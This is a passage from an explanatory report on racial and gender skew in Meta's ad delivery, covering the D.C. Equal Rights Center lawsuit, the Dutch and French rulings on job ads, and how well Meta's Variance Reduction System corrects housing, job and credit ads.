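Meta also argued that the center was using the wrong part of the Human Rights Act. A separate clause on advertisements forbids only those that indicate a business will refuse someone service. Williams found that this clause did not apply because the center was objecting to who received the ads, not to any message in them. That helped the center, but her reading of "indicates" could weaken the truck drivers' first claim, which is that choosing who receives a job ad can itself indicate a preference. The drivers are relying on different laws, so her decision doesn't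 settle their claim.

Meta also argued that the center had not adequately alleged either intentional discrimination or an unjustified disparate impact. Williams thought it was enough, at this point, for the center to connect a specific practice, Meta's use of its delivery algorithm, to a racial disparity in which Black users were more likely to see certain ads. She did not examine whether Meta might have a good reason for the practice.

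Meta answered the deception claim by arguing that the center had not identified any misleading statements. Williams found several in the complaint, including those about relevance, and noted that the center did not have to show that anyone had been misled.

Meta's last defense was Section 230. Williams followed a 2024 decision by Judge Kravitz, of the same court, in a separate case between the District and Meta. Under that decision, Section 230 protects a platform only from claims over harm that originates in particular content from someone else. Williams held that Section 230 did not cover the center's claim because the claim concerned Meta's steering of the ads by race rather than what the colleges had written. She held this even though Meta would have had nothing to steer if the colleges had not supplied any ads.

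This reasoning suits a case about delivery better than the California court's, since it doesn't depend on the idea that choosing an ad's readers helps develop its content. But Meta could reply that the harm depends partly on what the ads are for, because the center says Black users are worse off partly because for-profit colleges are often expensive and poor in quality. Williams noted that neither the U.S. Supreme Court nor the District's highest court had decided how far Section 230 protects platforms in this situation.

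A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Williams therefore did not find that Meta steers college ads by race, and she did not assess the 2024 experiment. She gave Meta until August 14, 2025 to answer the complaint. The federal government's retreat from disparate impact does not directly affect the case, because the center sued under the District's own laws.

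### Job ads in Europe

Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain, bought Facebook ads for real openings on the job site Indeed, using gender-neutral pictures and wording. After about a week it checked who had seen them. Ads for electricians and repair workers had gone mainly to men, and ads for teachers and hairdressers mainly to women, according to *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026), the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's interview with Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that Facebook's own figures showed ads for mechanics going overwhelmingly to men. KVIA reported that Global Witness found similar patterns in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa.

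These tests are weaker evidence about cause than the comparison between Domino's and Instacart, because mechanics and preschool teachers need different qualifications. After Global Witness complained to British regulators, Facebook told the group that its system tries to show people the ads that will interest them most.

In 2023, Global Witness, Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French group Fondation des Femmes took their findings to the equality bodies and data protection authorities of France and the Netherlands. In the Dutch case, Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

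The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on February 18, 2025 that Meta's Irish company, which runs Facebook in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job ads. Indirect discrimination is roughly the European equivalent of disparate impact. According to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, a statement by Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, showing job ads to users is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta may not discriminate in providing it. The institute found the tests strong enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to disprove.

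Meta did not succeed. The Institute held that the company had a duty to monitor whether its algorithm was reinforcing stereotypes and to counteract any it found, and that Meta had not shown it was doing this. The complainants could therefore win without explaining how the algorithm worked, which only Meta knows.

The groups had also complained about age because Facebook had shown some of the ads more to certain age groups, but Bannor said the Institute did not find age discrimination. She also said Meta had acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm used data such as age, gender, interests and location. If her account is right, it is relevant to proving that Meta used sex directly, but it may not apply to American job ads. The Equal Rights Center notes that Meta said in 2023 it had changed its delivery systems for housing, job and credit ads so that they do not consider protected characteristics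 users report.

France's Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, similarly found on October 10, 2025 that Facebook's system for distributing job ads treated users differently because of their gender and was indirect discrimination, according to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. The watchdog recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France take steps to make job ads non-discriminatory, and gave them three months. Meta rejected the ruling on November 4, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

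Neither decision is binding on Meta, because the Dutch Institute issues opinions and the French Defender issues recommendations. The groups would need a court or another regulator to compel a change. In the October 2026 interview, Bannor called the Dutch decision a precedent and the first time a European country had held a big technology company to account under its equal treatment law. She did not mention any change Meta had made in response. Anadolu Ajansı reported that Meta had extended its limits on targeting by age, gender and postcode to the European Union, but those limits apply to how advertisers select an audience, and the two rulings were about how Meta delivers the ads. The complaints to the data protection authorities could put more pressure on Meta, because those authorities can impose fines.

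## Whether the housing remedy works for job and credit ads

Meta voluntarily extended its Variance Reduction System (VRS) from housing ads to job and credit ads. In the first independent test of the system, VRS brought the makeup of the audience that saw ads labeled as housing close to that of the eligible audience. It had much less effect when the researchers relabeled one of those ads as a job or credit ad.

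### How VRS adjusts an audience

As Meta explains in its 2023 white paper, VRS does not adjust a new ad during its first batch of impressions, but counts who received them. It then compares those viewers with the eligible audience, adjusts the ad's bids, and counts again after each further batch.

VRS uses the sex that users have given Meta. Meta doesn't record users' race, so VRS estimates it from their surname and ZIP code, using Census statistics. It starts with the probability of each race based on the surname, then adjusts for the racial makeup of the ZIP code. If the probability for one group (Black, Hispanic, white or other) reaches 50%, VRS counts the user in that group. It also adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race.

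Meta measures the eligible audience in impressions, counting all the ads its members saw on Meta in the past 30 days, so people who scroll a lot count for more than people who rarely log on. Suppose eligible men saw 400,000 ads of any kind in that time and eligible women saw 600,000. The target for a job ad would then be an audience that is 60% women, even if equal numbers of men and women were eligible.

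If an ad has reached too few women, VRS aims to raise its bids for women and lower them for men. It does this by applying a fixed multiplier to the bid in the auction formula. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they chose the multipliers at Meta. The upward multiplier would have put a housing ad first in about 40% of past auctions, and the downward one would have put it last in about 85%.

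VRS receives a numerical summary of the past activity of the person about to see an ad, but not that person's sex or race. Meta trained VRS in simulations to predict from such summaries whether showing someone the ad would reduce the imbalance. VRS uses separate models for sex and race, and it raises the bid only if the outputs of both support doing so.

### The formula and the truck-driver ad

VRS tries to reduce an ad's variance, which it calculates separately for sex and race:

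Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

The sum covers every group. The result is the share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the ad's actual audience to match its eligible audience.

Without the users of unknown sex, the North Carolina truck-driver ad's audience was about 95% men and 5% women, compared with 46% men and 54% women among the job hunters whom the drivers' lawyers used as a baseline. On those figures:

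Variance = ½ × (|0.46 − 0.95| + |0.54 − 0.05|) = 0.49

The variance limit for most housing ads is 0.10. The variance here would have been about 0.36 even if the employer had targeted people interested in trucks, 41% of whom were women.

These figures are rough because the lawyers' baseline is a national count of people, used in place of a local count of impressions that only Meta has. The ad also ran before Meta applied VRS to job ads, so it shows how large a correction some job ads need but is not evidence that VRS failed to make one.

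The formula does not include age. If it did, and VRS compared people aged 55 or over with everyone younger, the ad would have had an age variance of about 0.17, since 11% of its viewers and 28% of the job hunters were 55 or over. Meta originally planned to include age, but announced in *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) that the first launch would cover only gender and estimated race. There is no public sign that Meta has added age since.

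### The housing targets

Meta's agreement with the Justice Department requires only a minimum percentage of housing ads to stay within the limit. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the targets and Meta's results for May to August 2024.

| Housing ads within the limit | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Result |
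|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the department accepted, recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each ad and got the same percentages. It also tested Meta's method on artificial data and found that the results depended on the 50% cutoff for estimating race, but it considered that cutoff standard practice.

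Guidehouse's review is good evidence that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but weaker evidence that the totals were right. In their 2025 evaluation of VRS, Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse could not examine Meta's internal data and ran no test ads. Guidehouse also received no information about what the ads cost, and Meta paid for the review.

Meta's engineers had their own evidence that VRS worked. In a two-week live experiment, Timmaraju and colleagues compared housing ads with and without it. VRS reduced the share of ads above the 10% limit by 76% for gender and 54% for race. For example, if 20% of ads exceeded the gender limit without VRS, about 5% would exceed it with VRS.

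### An independent test

Meta had started using VRS for US job and credit ads by October 26, 2023, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). Austin, Meta's vice president of civil rights, gave no targets for these ads, such as how much variance Meta would accept in a job ad or how many job ads would have to meet that standard. Guidehouse's reviews cover only housing ads.

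Imana and colleagues tested VRS by running the same ad twice, once labeled as housing to turn VRS on and once without a label. They couldn't use real housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to label those. They chose six others:

- A hair product, which they expected Meta to show mostly to Black women.
- Golf, which they expected Meta to show mostly to white men.
- Arizona State University and Colorado State University, two of the public universities from the earlier education audit.
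- An insurance product and a financial product.

Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. The researchers aimed it at 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They tested each of the six ads for race and for gender on three audiences, which made 36 pairs.

Without VRS, race variance was above 10% in all 18 race pairs. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender variance was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of 18 pairs, so there was little to correct. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that VRS can correct a racial skew, but it gives little evidence of how VRS would affect an ad as unbalanced by sex as the truck-driver ad.

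The researchers didn't know Meta's actual baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with VRS, which gave 42% Black and 58% white. This is partly circular because it assumes that VRS works. But they also found that about 43% of the voters Meta had matched to real accounts were Black, which supports their estimate.

### Job and credit labels

The researchers then ran the hair-product ad with an employment label and with a credit label, each on three audiences. The variances below use their estimated baseline of 42% Black users.

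| Label on the hair-product ad | Black share of impressions | Approximate race variance |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 43–44% | 0.01–0.02 |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 0.13–0.18 |
| None (no VRS) | 60–65% | 0.18–0.23 |

The ads used the same picture and text each time, so their content can't explain why the housing label worked so much better. Imana and colleagues concluded that Meta applied more lenient standards to job and credit ads. That is the most likely explanation, though the researchers couldn't see Meta's settings.

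Even the small improvement under the job and credit labels may not be due to VRS. Meta says it also doesn't use people's stated age or gender when delivering housing, job and credit ads, so adding any of the three labels could change delivery in two ways that the experiment can't separate.

This comparison used a single ad, which wasn't for a job or a loan, and measured only race. Real job ads might produce different results, and Meta may have tightened its standards since. Still, Meta has published no comparable figures for job or credit ads that contradict the finding.

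There is especially little evidence on credit ads. These three runs appear to be the only published test of VRS with a credit label. The truck drivers' charge, the Equal Rights Center's lawsuit and the two European decisions aren't about credit, and Liapes cited an audit of credit ads only to support her case about insurance.

### Fewer viewers at a higher price

Advertisers in the study also got less for their money overall with VRS. Across the 36 pairs, the version with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. Meta says in its white paper that adjusting bids doesn't necessarily change what an advertiser pays, because the price also depends on competing ads, which may be true of a single auction.

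The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers gave the two versions of each ad separate audiences to keep them from bidding against each other, but the versions may then have faced different competition from other advertisers. Meta also excludes some data when it delivers labeled ads, which may explain part of the difference.

A more serious objection is that VRS can level down, making groups more equal by showing an ad less to the better-served group without showing it more to the other. The invented truck-driver ad from the explanation of the auction scored $0.27 for men and $0.23 for women, and each group had 1,000 slots. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, Meta can bring the variance to zero in two different ways.

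| Change | Men's slots won | Women's slots won | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 100 | 0.33 |
| Raise the women's score to $0.27 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Lower the men's score to $0.23 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Women gain 400 slots in the first solution and none in the second. The settlement accepts both.

Lowering bids doesn't always cause leveling down, because an advertiser who spends less on men may have more left to spend on women. But Imana and colleagues did find it. In four of the six paired runs of the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of the ad with VRS. In a fifth, one group saw much less of it and the other didn't see correspondingly more. The researchers later corrected an error in the figures for men, but their conclusions didn't change.

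Meta might be reluctant to stop lowering bids because, in its live experiment, a version of VRS that could only raise bids was much less effective than one that could raise or lower them. The raise-only version reduced the share of ads over the limit by 54% for gender and 30% for race. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that VRS not reduce an ad's total impressions, or having Meta bear some of the cost.

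### What the targets don't measure

The settlement measures ad delivery by impressions rather than by the number of people reached. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, the ad's gender variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men as women have seen it. The researchers don't show that Meta delivers ads this way, but a target based on the number of people reached would rule it out.

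The targets also give every ad equal weight, whether it had 1,000 impressions or a million, so Meta could meet them without correcting the ads with the most impressions. The race target, for example, lets 19% of housing ads exceed the 10% limit. When the researchers analyzed nearly 33,000 political ads with 1.3 billion impressions in total, the 19% with the most impressions accounted for 79% of that total.

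No one has caught Meta using this loophole in the rules, either. Political spending may be more concentrated than spending on housing or job ads. Guidehouse's results were slightly better for ads with over 1,000 impressions than for the wider group, and Meta says small ads are harder to correct because VRS has fewer chances to correct them. But neither point is evidence about the very largest campaigns. Guidehouse could check by reporting how many impressions the noncompliant ads had.

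*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) argues that VRS falls short of the minimum standards for a nondiscriminatory system. Ebadolahi is one of the truck drivers' lawyers and wrote the paper for Upturn, a technology policy group, with feedback from two of the researchers who tested VRS. The paper relies on their test, so it doesn't independently confirm the results. It also discusses what VRS doesn't cover, such as disability, national origin and combinations of traits.

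VRS treats sex and race separately, so it can miss disparities that affect a combination of the two. Suppose an eligible audience has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. An ad that goes half to white women and half to Black men has no variance by sex or by race, even though no Black women see it.

### Education, insurance and banking

Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, its rules for advertisers, still didn't list education in May 2026, even though VRS seems able to handle education ads. When Imana and colleagues labeled their university ads as housing, VRS brought the race variance below 10% every time.

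Financial ads have changed more. In January 2025 Meta replaced the American credit category with a broader one for financial products and services. Jon Loomer's *Financial Products and Services*, a post on a marketing blog, quotes Meta's announcement that the new category would add insurance, bank accounts, investment services and payment services. American insurers that use the category can no longer select viewers by age or gender, one of the practices Liapes had challenged.

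It is less clear whether Meta now also corrects the delivery of these ads. Imana and colleagues expected VRS to cover the new category from January 2025. Meta's rules describe the limits on audience selection but don't mention VRS.

### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler way to reach a balanced audience. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared this with a single $20 campaign using VRS, again in 36 pairs. In the vast majority of cases, splitting the budget reached more people in each group and cost less per person.

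Splitting the budget equally between men and women doesn't guarantee an equal audience. If reaching 1,000 men costs $10 and reaching 1,000 women costs $12.50, a $20 budget split evenly would reach 1,000 men and 800 women. The researchers therefore offer the method as proof that VRS costs more than it has to, not as a finished replacement.

An employer couldn't easily do this itself. Advertisers in the special ad category can't select viewers by gender, and most employers don't know the race of the people they want to reach. Splitting the ads by two sexes, four racial groups and six age bands would also require 48 campaigns, each with its own budget. Meta could do the splitting automatically, as it already does for other kinds of campaign, but it would have to rely on the same estimates of race that it uses for VRS.

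Splitting a budget by race and sex also carries a legal risk, because it openly uses those traits to decide who gets an ad. That could invite a claim of disparate treatment even if the purpose is to include everyone. VRS avoids using the traits directly, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that the end effect is the same if VRS achieves its goal. A court might still treat the two methods differently, since intentional discrimination claims often depend on whether a company used the trait itself.

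### After court oversight ended

No public record found so far shows whether Meta has kept, changed or dropped VRS since June 2026, when court oversight of the housing settlement was due to end. The most recent review listed on the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* page is from October 2024, revised that December. The department last updated the page in January 2025, so there may be later reviews it doesn't list. In December 2023, Austin promised to post future reports on Meta's own page, but that page hasn't been updated since.

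The end of oversight made no legal difference for job and credit ads, because Meta has been free to weaken VRS or turn it off for those ads since first applying it to them in 2023.
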